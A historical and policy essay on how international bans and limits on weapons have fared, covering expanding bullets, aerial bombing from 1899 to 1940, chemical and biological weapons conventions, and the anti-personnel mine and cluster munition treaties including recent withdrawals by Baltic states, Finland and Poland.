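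The US Army acted on the new policy in 2015, when it began a competition for a new pistol and said it would consider expanding ammunition. It later adopted the M1153, a 9 mm hollow-point cartridge, alongside an ordinary jacketed one, mainly for situations where a bullet might pass through its target and hit someone else. This is a small departure from the 1899 rule, because soldiers do most of their shooting with rifles. If law alone had kept hollow points out of American rifles, the army should have begun using them in rifles after the 2015 manual. It has not done so on any publicly visible scale, which supports Parks's argument about practical reasons. It may also mean that lawful rifle bullets had become good enough.

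### Lawful bullets with similar effects

Within about a decade of the conference, the main European armies had lawful bullets that tended to tumble in the body. France, Germany, Russia and Britain all replaced round-nosed bullets with pointed ones, mainly because the pointed ones flew better. A pointed bullet is heavier towards the rear, so without spin it would tend to fly tail-first. In the body, the spin no longer keeps it stable and it often turns over, which can do more damage than passing straight through. Cornish thinks the wounds were arguably worse than those from Dum Dums.

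The British version, the Mark VII of 1910, had an aluminium nose in front of a lead core, which moved the weight even further back. According to Andrew, the army had treated its previous round as a stopgap until it could find a more effective one that complied with the ban. In British tests on freshly killed sheep and horses in 1911, the Mark VII tumbled in 63 per cent of the wounds. The army had therefore recovered much of the wounding power it had given up, though less dependably, with a bullet that had no exposed lead at the nose.

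Bullets can also break up. Parks describes tests from the 1980s in which the American version of a standard 7.62 mm NATO bullet stayed whole in soft tissue, while the German version quickly turned sideways and fragmented. Germany's 1992 military manual nevertheless forbade bullets that deform in the body or tumble early. Its author admitted to Parks that he had not known about the problem and had not consulted the army's ammunition specialists. That year Germany introduced a new bullet, which stayed whole in German tests at 25 and 50 metres but broke up when Americans fired it into ballistic gel at ten metres. Parks does not accuse Germany of breaking the declaration, and other armies' rifle bullets have fragmented before and since 1899.

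Open-tip bullets show how hard it can be to judge a bullet by its construction. Snipers use them because they are more accurate, and the small hole at the nose is a by-product of how manufacturers form the jacket. Armies were slow to adopt them because they look like hollow points. In 2010 the US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps adopted an open-tip rifle round for general combat, the Mk 318, designed to pass through car windows and behave more consistently in the body.

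### What the ban changed

The ban clearly changed the design of military bullets. It probably changed wounds too, but by less. Expansion makes large wounds more dependably than tumbling does, and soldiers would not have complained about rounds that went straight through people if every lawful bullet wounded like a Dum Dum. But some lawful bullets are very destructive, and Coupland and Loye conclude that a state can obey the treaty's strict wording without achieving its purpose. This also partly explains the good record of compliance. Expanding bullets were useful, unlike many weapons that states give up, but armies could soon get much of the benefit in other ways.

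States have had chances to extend the rule from the design of bullets to the wounds they cause. At meetings between 1997 and 2001 to prepare a review of the CCW, governments considered a proposal to study bullet wounds scientifically, with an international testing facility. They rejected it and kept small bullets off the agenda. They had an obvious military interest in doing so, but a rule about wounds would also have been hard to apply, because the same bullet can pass a test at 25 metres and fail at ten, as in the German case.

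By contrast, anyone who picks up a cartridge can see whether the lead is exposed, which gives the 1899 rule a crude check that Protocol IV lacks. In 1914 Germany could point to the bare lead nose of the British revolver round, and Britain withdrew it. Accusations based on wounds were much less reliable, because few people at the time knew that ordinary pointed bullets tumbled, and people often blamed the resulting wounds on Dum Dums.

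## Why did the limits on bombing from the air fail?

Between 1899 and 1939 governments tried to restrict bombing from the air with a ban on a weapon, a limit on a capability and several rules on use. None protected cities throughout the Second World War. The ban and the limit failed because states would not give up their aircraft, while the rules on use restrained Britain and Germany for almost a year before they collapsed. Because all these measures covered the same military activity, the case helps in comparing kinds of restriction, although aircraft developed from drifting balloons to long-range bombers over those forty years.

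| Restriction | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons | Ban on a weapon | Expired in 1905 |
| 1907 renewal of the declaration | Ban on a weapon | Most great powers stayed out |
| 1907 rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means" | Rule on use | Governments disagreed about what "undefended" meant |
| 1923 Hague air rules | Rule on use | Never became a treaty |
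| 1932–34 proposals to abolish bombers or all military aircraft | Limit on a capability | No agreement |
| 1938 League of Nations resolution and 1939 appeal by President Roosevelt | Rule on use | Collapsed in 1940 |
| 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | Rule on use | In force, often broken |

### The balloon ban

Governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the balloon ban in 1899, because balloons were poor weapons. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, it sent over paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrians. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes Captain Crozier's official report on the conference, in which he argued that balloonists could not aim, so they would hit people uninvolved in the fighting and gain "no practical advantage".

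By the time the five-year ban expired in September 1905, inventors had built steerable airships. At the second Hague conference, in 1907, states divided over renewing the ban, largely according to whether they had such airships. France, the leading air power, opposed renewal. Germany had a large fleet of airships, and Russia was quickly building one. None of the three signed the new ban, and neither did Italy or Japan. Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, ratified it.

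The *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (reproduced in the UK Treaty Series, 1910), like the bullet declaration, stopped applying once a non-member joined the fighting. France, Germany and Russia were not members, so it could hardly apply to any large European war.

The Hague ban on bombing from the air failed when the states with aircraft refused to renew it, before Germany attacked from the air in 1914. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany did so despite the Hague bans, and they cite an airship raid on Liège that killed nine Belgian civilians. But the raid broke neither ban, because the first had expired and Germany had never joined the second.

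The 1907 ban is still formally in force, but it has never applied to a war. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that it "is not binding and will not be observed". Britain released balloons trailing wires to damage German power lines, and in 1944 Japan began launching about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs towards North America. In 2025 Ukraine, which is not a party to the ban, used armed balloons against Russian oil refineries. The United States and China are parties. Balloons have only just become useful again, and the Lieber Institute article, by an American military lawyer writing in a personal capacity, already recommends that the United States withdraw so that it can use armed balloons without looking like a lawbreaker.

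### From undefended towns to military targets

In 1907 France instead proposed a rule on how aircraft could be used. The regulations on land warfare already forbade armies to bombard undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by whatever means" so that the rule covered aircraft too. States with aircraft could accept this because it put the same limit on bombs dropped from the air as on artillery shells.

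The rule made more sense for armies than for aircraft. An army has little reason to shell a town it can march into, so "undefended" had a fairly clear meaning on the ground. An aircraft cannot occupy a town, and its crew may want to destroy an arms factory hundreds of miles from the nearest enemy soldier. As Roberts explains, one reading of "undefended" protects every place without fortifications or troops, which would include many factory towns. But *The dark legacy of Nuremberg* (von Bernstorff and Mensching, 2023) cites the American scholar James Garner, who thought that a town was defended against aircraft only if it had anti-aircraft guns and used them. On that view, using those guns to protect a city also made it lawful to bomb the city.

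In the First World War Germany made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, and the Allies bombed German cities. The raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people, compared with some 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war. The raids did little military damage but terrified Londoners. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) after the war, maintained that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. Scharre and Lamberth found no evidence for the figure. The British therefore came out of the war afraid of bombers and overestimating what they could do.

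Lawyers and officers from six states met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 to write rules for air warfare. They replaced the old test of whether a town had defences with a test of what the aircrew was aiming at. Aircraft could bomb only military objectives, such as troops, depots, arms factories and railways in military use, and could never bomb to terrorise civilians. Away from the land battle, they could not attack a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, they could bomb a town if the military forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

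The delegates also had simpler options. The Dutch and the Japanese wanted to forbid all bombing of towns away from the land battle, and the Italians would have allowed it only where no civilian came to harm. The final draft followed an American text more closely, and it never became a treaty. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) criticized the word "indiscriminate" as too loose. It also objected to placing limits on airmen that did not bind the soldiers and sailors fighting beside them.

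### The attempt to abolish bombers

At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, several governments proposed getting rid of the aircraft themselves. The United States suggested abolishing bombers. Afghanistan, which British aircraft had bombed in 1919, asked states to give up both bombers and bombing from the air, in a memorandum that the League of Nations (1932) summarised. Germany wanted the conference to class all military aviation as offensive, so that states would have to abolish it or put it under international control.

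The conference's Air Commission rejected the German motion by 22 votes to seven, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). The German delegate's argument was awkward for the others because the victors of 1918 had abolished German military aviation on the grounds that it was aggressive. The commission then decided that all air armaments could be used for attack to some extent, while leaving open their use in defence. This was true, but it gave delegates no agreed way to distinguish a bomber from any other military aeroplane.

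Civil aviation made the problem worse because a state could convert airliners, which also carried heavy loads over long distances, into bombers. Aviation was dual-use, so a limit on military aircraft could work only if governments also controlled a growing civilian industry. If France scrapped its bombers, its safety would depend partly on what Germany did with its airliners, and Germany had one of the largest airlines in Europe. France therefore proposed to place civil aviation, along with bombers, at the disposal of the League or another international body. In July 1932 the conference agreed in principle that states should regulate civil aircraft and publish full details of them, with an international regime for the types most open to misuse. Britain's draft treaty of 1933 made the complete abolition of military aircraft depend on effective supervision of civil flying, but delegates never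 agreed on a system to provide it.

Britain had a further reason to resist. In Iraq and on the north-west frontier of India, the RAF bombed villages to put down unrest, which cost much less than sending soldiers. Hansard (1932), the record of the British parliament, shows that the government promised in July to "go to any length" to protect civilians from bombing, then proposed a complete ban on bombing "save within the limits to be laid down as precisely as possible". The Spectator's *The Limitation of Air Warfare* (1932) called this ambiguous and noted that the government still rejected the American proposal to abolish bombers. Hanke's *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* (1993) documents that, inside the government, the Air Ministry, which ran the bombers, recommended adopting the unratified Hague rules on how to use them.

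In March 1933 Britain submitted a complete treaty text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which made the exception explicit. It prohibited bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", as the Press Association's *Disarmament* reported. The newspaper report *To Abolish Bombing* describes the strong objections that followed in May. Delegates asked sarcastically why people in remote regions should not share the fruits of civilisation. Wellington Koo, speaking for China, described what foreign air raids had done to his country, and the American delegate wanted a ban without exceptions.

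British politicians also disagreed about the exception. Hansard (1933) records one member of parliament asking the government to reconsider it and another, Captain Harold Balfour, urging the government to stand firm. Balfour called aircraft the "sole economical means" of meeting Britain's treaty obligations in some territories, and said that returning to ground warfare would cause heavier casualties.

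The exception for colonial policing embarrassed Britain and gave other governments an excuse, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The draft treaty passed its first reading with the exception still in it. Germany left the Disarmament Conference in October 1933, and France then had little reason to scrap its bombers. In 1934, with the conference close to collapse, its president, Arthur Henderson, took the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, one last plan, which outlawed bombing except for colonial policing and attacks on submarines. Time reported that Barthou was unimpressed, and noted that France had many submarines, as well as bombers that could reach Berlin in under four hours.

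The British feared for their own cities as much as anyone and were ready to ban the bombing of states that could bomb them back. But they insisted on being allowed to bomb people in their colonies, who could not retaliate in kind.

### How restraint broke down in 1939 and 1940

After Geneva, governments went back to rules on use. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told parliament that international law already required aircraft not to attack civilians deliberately, to aim only at military targets they could identify, and to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League unanimously adopted a resolution in almost the same words that September. Germany had left the League in 1933, but Hanke found one of the resolution's sentences, nearly word for word, in the German air force's 1939 instructions.

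British orders of 1939 were also strict. According to the orders, which Hanke quotes, it was "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target known to be there but that crews could not locate. However, the orders covered only the opening stages of the war and, according to a covering letter, did not necessarily represent later policy. Von Bernstorff and Mensching quote another British document of the time, whose writer felt sure that the restriction would not last but thought Britain "obviously cannot be the first to take the gloves off". They also cite a German officer's diary, according to which Hitler told his commanders in October 1939 that he would publicly promise to obey the rules but would attack open cities.

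On 1 September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities if their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was meanwhile bombing Poland heavily, and it justified the attacks on Warsaw by pointing out that the city had defences. The 1907 rule allowed that excuse because it protected only undefended towns. Scharre and Lamberth think it probably mattered more that Poland could do very little in return. It managed a single air attack on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau.

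Germany treated Britain much more carefully. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first, because he did not want to provoke an air war. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land. In May 1940, German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,000 people. Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in more than a dozen German cities.

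Even then, both governments officially aimed at military targets. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told his crews to make every effort to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and only Hitler could order "terror attacks" in reprisal. But British bombers were so inaccurate that in practice they were bombing cities. In August 1941 a British official, David Butt, studied photographs taken by the bombers and found that only about one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it.

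On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply. Hitler said in a speech that if the British attacked German cities on a large scale, "we will eradicate their cities", and in September Germany began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London and other British cities. In February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. By the RAF's estimate, Bomber Command left more than 20 German cities at least 40 per cent destroyed. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the war, which ended after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

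### Military value, unclear lines or bad luck?

Watts argues that states rarely accept limits on a weapon or vehicle that lets them reach enemy targets they could not reach before. Aircraft let a state attack an enemy's factories and capital without first defeating its army. This argument explains the failure of the balloon ban well, since most of the states that refused to renew it had, or were building, the means to break it. It also helps explain why no great power disarmed in the air at Geneva.

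Military value is a weaker explanation for what happened in 1939 and 1940. Britain had built its air force around long-range bombing and believed that attacks on cities could be decisive, yet it held its bombers back for months. This is consistent with Watts's view that limits on a weapon's use may hold even where a ban would fail. His theory explains why the balloon ban and the Geneva proposals failed, but not why the rules on use collapsed.

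Scharre and Lamberth argue that the rules on bombing were a matter of degree, so neither side had an obvious place to stop as bombing spread from ships to military targets on land and then to cities. Britain and Germany withheld poison gas throughout the same war, and "no gas" was a much simpler rule. Leaders could also control gas more easily because they could keep it locked in central stores, whereas bombers were in constant use and a lost crew could bomb a forbidden target by mistake.

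A complete ban on bombing would probably not have lasted better, because no air force would have accepted it. The 1899 declaration was such a ban, and the Dutch and Japanese proposal of 1923 was nearly as simple. Governments rejected both once accepting them meant giving something up. Scharre and Lamberth stress that bombing cities achieved little, but a complete ban would also have protected troops, bridges and supply lines. Germany's fast-moving attacks in 1939 and 1940 depended on aircraft working closely with the army. A ban on gas did not require any country to give up its main way of fighting. Governments would accept only unclear rules on bombing, because clear ones would have required them to give up too much.

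Accident and retaliation explain when the limits failed better than why. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that neither side suddenly decided that bombing cities was in its interest, and that each believed it was only answering the other. The stray bombs of 24 August and the false death toll from Rotterdam support this account. But an accident was very likely once many crews were flying at night. If one sortie in a thousand strays over the enemy's capital, a thousand sorties give a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. A rule that one lost crew can end will not survive a long air war. The private remarks on both sides also suggest that officials expected the restraint to be temporary.

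Fear of retaliation seems to have done more than any legal text to sustain restraint while it lasted. Germany accepted Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians, yet it bombed Warsaw while at first sparing London. Britain drew a similar distinction between Europe and its colonies.

Governments refused the limit on a capability, which fits the common view. But the ban on a specific weapon also failed, for a similar reason: states with aircraft wanted to use them. The rules on use lasted longest in practice, although they were the vaguest of the three.

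### The rules since 1945

After the war, the victors did not prosecute anyone at Nuremberg for how they had waged air warfare, and their own bombing had been at least as destructive as Germany's. In 1949 the United Nations' International Law Commission declined even to study the laws of war. Some members argued that regulating how states fought was pointless now that war was illegal. Von Bernstorff and Mensching believe that this silence did lasting harm, because it let wartime practice weaken the older rule that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers.

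States wrote detailed rules only in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It covers air attacks on targets on land, according to the ICRC's casebook. It forbids attacking civilians, making attacks meant to terrorise them, and treating a whole city as one target because it contains several separate military targets. An attack on a lawful target is also illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. The protocol bans reprisals against civilians too, so a state bound by it can no longer legally attack civilians in response to its enemy's crimes. Britain reserved a right to such reprisals when it ratified in 1998. The United States and Israel never joined, though both accept that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm.

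Protocol III to the CCW, a separate agreement from 1980, forbids aircraft to drop incendiary weapons on any target inside a concentration of civilians. Watts points out that armies kept the right to use incendiaries against soldiers, because few other weapons are as good at reaching troops in fortified positions.

These rules have had mixed results in recent wars. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a mistake and disciplined nobody. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Protocol I, but since 2022 Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukrainian cities and power stations with missiles and drones. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for a former Russian defence minister and three commanders over the attacks on the power grid. In Gaza, Israel has said it attacks fighters and military sites hidden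 among civilians, while UN human rights officials have accused it of causing disproportionate harm. By the end of July 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 60,000 dead, including fighters.

These wars weaken the idea that the rules failed in 1940 mainly because bombers were inaccurate. Crews can now hit a chosen building, and the operator of a small drone can watch the person it is about to strike. This accuracy makes the rules easier to obey, but it does not make a government want to obey them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately killed civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

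Governments have changed how they justify bombing. The British order of 1942 named civilian morale as the objective, whereas Russia and Israel both insist that they attack military targets. That change gives courts and critics a standard to apply. But each attacker still decides for itself what counts as a military target and how much harm is excessive, so the two sides have no common test for whether one of them has broken the limits.

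## How have the bans on gas, germ weapons, land mines and cluster munitions fared?

The powers that burned each other's cities in the Second World War hardly used poison gas on the battlefield, although armies had fired tens of millions of gas shells in the First. Between the wars, states had replaced a very narrow ban on gas with a much broader one, which did better. This fits poorly with the common view that narrow bans last. The complete bans on germ weapons, land mines and cluster munitions provide further tests of that view.

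| Treaty | What members may not do | How members check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 gas declaration | Fire projectiles whose only purpose is to spread gas | No inspection | Collapsed in 1915 |
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Use gas or germ weapons in war | No inspection | Mostly held between armies that could retaliate |
| 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Develop, make or own germ weapons | No inspection | The Soviet Union cheated in secret for about two decades |
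| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Develop, make, own or use chemical weapons | International inspectors | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria broke the ban |
| 1997 mine treaty | Make, own, transfer or use anti-personnel mines | Annual reports | Five members have left and Ukraine has "suspended" it |
| 2008 cluster munition treaty | Make, own, transfer or use cluster munitions | Annual reports | No confirmed use by a member, and one has left |

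### The gap in the 1899 ban

The 1899 declaration on gas projectiles applied only in wars among its members. The United States voted against it, and Watts quotes the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, as saying that people had always called new weapons barbarous but armies had ended up adopting them.

Both sides tried gas soon after war broke out in 1914. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the French army began in August with tear gas grenades, which French police had already used, but the gas drifted away in the open. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, and in January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians. Neither attack had any effect, and in the second the gas turned to liquid in the cold. The October shells also carried shrapnel, so Germany could claim that spreading gas was not their only purpose.

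On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders, and the wind carried it towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and many others fled. German infantry were reluctant to follow their own gas, so the army did not exploit the gap in the French line. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the Hague declaration banned only gas from projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this argument technically correct but clearly against the spirit of the ban. Germany had also accepted a more general Hague rule against "poison or poisoned weapons".

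A better-worded declaration would probably not have saved the ban. By spring 1915 the armies were stuck in trenches and looking for any way out, and nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve. Germany also feared that France would use it first, perhaps partly because of false reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell. In April Germany could defend its use of cylinders by citing the loophole in the declaration. The British copied the method a few months later at Loos, where the wind blew the chlorine back onto their own troops. Both sides then moved to gas shells, even though the declaration plainly forbade them.

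By the end of the First World War, the two sides had used 21 different toxic agents in 66 million artillery shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead, because armies learned to protect their soldiers with masks and other gear.

### The 1925 protocol and the war that followed

The victors first tried to ban gas in a 1922 treaty that also restricted submarines, but France never ratified it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused the treaty's wording on gas and added germ weapons. It forbids using any poisonous gases or similar liquids and materials in war, however an army delivers them, so the German argument of 1915 would no longer work.

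The protocol covered a broad range of methods but banned only their use, so states could still make and store gas. Many also declared when they ratified that the ban would stop binding them if an enemy used gas against them, which made it a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified when the Second World War began.

Italy broke the protocol ten years after its adoption. In its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and villagers. Both countries were parties to the protocol. Italy defended its use of gas by citing Ethiopian atrocities against Italian prisoners. Japan then used gas in small amounts against China, which had no gas weapons.

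The major powers showed more restraint towards each other. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet Scharre and Lamberth found only a few isolated incidents of gas use between European armies, all in Poland and possibly unauthorised. German leaders clearly had no moral objection to gas, since Germany used it to murder people on an enormous scale in the death camps, where the victims could not retaliate.

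### "No gas" or useless gas?

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained why "no gas" works as a focal point. Enemies can hardly negotiate limits in the middle of a war, so each has to guess what limit the other would observe. Many possible rules would allow some gas, such as using it only against soldiers, only in defence of one's own territory, or only after a warning. Any of these might be sensible, but neither side could know which one the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could end all restraint. With "no gas", neither side has to guess, and there is little room for gradual escalation because any use is a breach.

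Scharre and Lamberth agree that the 1925 protocol was a helpful focal point but do not think it was decisive. They think the main difference from 1915 was that everyone now knew gas would not change the outcome of a battle. Each side expected gas attacks to bring retaliation and make the fighting more horrible for no gain. British plans fit this account. If Germany invaded, Britain intended to drop explosives on troops landing on the beaches and keep gas for ports the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection.

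Gas did have some military value, though much less against an enemy who also had it. Forcing soldiers into masks helps an army whose enemy cannot reply with gas, but the advantage mostly cancels out if both sides have it. German chemists had developed nerve agents, which can kill in tiny doses and through the skin, and the Allies had nothing like them. Germany still did not use them, and its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

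The later breaches support this reading. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s and in March 1988 killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them at Halabja. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas in the Iran-Iraq war, but the evidence against Iraq is far stronger. The Syrian government gassed rebel-held towns. Many of the victims were civilians without masks, and few of the targets could retaliate with chemical weapons. The rule was equally simple in all these wars, so simplicity cannot explain why some governments kept it and others did not.

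Schelling's argument does help explain why the restraint, once it existed, survived accidents. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas, in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas injured hundreds of people and killed dozens, but it did not start a gas war. Stray bombs on London had helped to end restraint in the air three years earlier, but by then both sides had been bombing targets on land for months. With gas, both sides were still observing a limit that their leaders could recognise.

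### Banning chemicals by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the Geneva Protocol. Members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, even in reply to an attack, and they must destroy any they have. The convention allows no reservations. It defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon, including those not yet invented, unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds only types and amounts that fit that purpose.

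This definition is extremely broad, yet it requires governments to give up little beyond the weapons. A state can make chlorine by the ton to clean its drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes an illegal weapon if an air force drops it on a town. Because the law depends on purpose, someone has to check what states do with their chemicals, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants and watch the destruction of stockpiles. By 2022, according to Scharre and Lamberth, states had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023.

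Syria showed the limits of inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus, and handed over its declared stocks. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in the town of Douma in 2018. Inspectors cannot remove all the chlorine from a country as they can a stockpile of sarin, because chlorine has many civilian uses.

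In Vietnam the United States used large quantities of tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers, and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not apply to it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as "a method of warfare". Tear gas has put the most strain on this ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In November 2024, and again in 2025, the OPCW, which oversees the convention, reported that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas. It did not say who had used it. The United States accused Russia in May 2024 of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use of chemicals had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of the same.

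Ukraine and its allies say Russian drones drop gas into trenches and dugouts to drive soldiers out, and other drones or artillery then kill them. Used this way, a chemical that kills few people by itself is militarily useful again. Russian forces have apparently not used nerve agents on the battlefield, so the rule still restrains them, but the limit in Ukraine has started to look like the "some gas" that Schelling thought would not hold.

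### Germ weapons: a broad ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose. Members may not develop, produce or store germs and toxins of types and in amounts that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member, including the Soviet Union while it existed, has a veto.

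The drafters could accept this partly because they thought they were giving up little, and cheating did not seem a great danger if nobody wanted the weapon. President Richard Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, when his officials considered such weapons militarily useless. Britain, which proposed the treaty, thought inspection was not technically possible at the time.

The Soviet government did want germ weapons. When it signed the treaty banning them, it was running a huge secret programme, which continued into the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. Scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 described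 the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

Many Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Neither government had a way to reassure the other, so reciprocity could not sustain the ban. In the 1990s members began negotiating an inspection system, largely because of what they had learned about the Soviet programme, but the United States rejected the result in 2001.

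Despite this enormous breach, there is no confirmed case of a member using germ weapons on a battlefield since the treaty took effect in 1975. The older ban on using the weapons has held, even though the ban on owning them failed. Using germ weapons would probably cause an outbreak that foreign doctors could investigate, and the user's own troops might catch the disease. Secret production has neither drawback. A narrower treaty, such as one that banned only anthrax, would have been just as easy to break in a secret laboratory.

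### Two bans on weapons that armies like

Armies have little use for germs, but they value anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. These mines let a few soldiers defend a long line, and they protect anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers trying to remove them. Mines also keep killing people after a war ends. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians.

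Governments first tried to regulate how armies used mines. A protocol to the CCW, revised in 1996, requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and requires armies either to fence and guard minefields or to use mines that destroy themselves. The United States, Russia and China belong to it. Campaigners thought the protocol was far too weak. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban outside the CCW, where decisions require consensus. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed in December 1997.

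Under the Ottawa treaty, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty permits no reservations, so members cannot reserve the right to retaliate with mines, as many states did with gas. Armies may still keep some substitutes, namely anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing the target.

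The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still had effects beyond its members, at least for a time. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the United States made no new mines, gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. American forces gave up little by this restraint, because they were mostly fighting insurgents in those years and would often have had to patrol through their own minefields. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

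States banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008. These are shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to go off and lie on the ground like mines. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, seeks out a single target and can disable itself. France, Germany and Sweden make artillery shells of this kind to destroy tanks, so they could join without giving up their most modern version of the weapon.

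Members of the cluster munitions treaty have a very good record. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since the treaty's adoption, and Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that they have destroyed 179 million submunitions. But few of the 112 members have fought the sort of war in which massed artillery matters. Outside the treaty, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar all used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. Mines Action Canada also lists nine countries with evidence of new production, including Israel, which announced in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped but has since resumed production under a contract with the Pentagon.

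The war in Ukraine shows why armies want cluster munitions. A state that is short of ammunition values a shell that covers a wide area with one shot, even if it leaves unexploded bomblets in the state's own fields. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch 2025), and President Biden defended the first by saying that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells. The United States and Turkey have since disclosed plans to send more.

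### Who has left, and why

Lithuania was the first state to leave either the land mine or the cluster munition ban. In July 2024 its parliament voted by 103 to one, with four abstentions, to withdraw from the cluster munition ban, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* quotes a statement in which the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter "when all countries adhere to them", and that Russia was using cluster munitions against Ukraine.

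The mine ban lost more members. In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland announced that it would leave too. All five gave the required six months' notice that summer. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had left by the end of December, Finland followed early in 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the danger to their region. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

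The five had complied for years before leaving. Finland joined only in 2012, after long worrying about how to defend its eastern border, and had destroyed about a million mines. Russia had never joined, so Kasčiūnas's argument was less about a broken promise than about the advantage a one-sided ban gives the side outside it.

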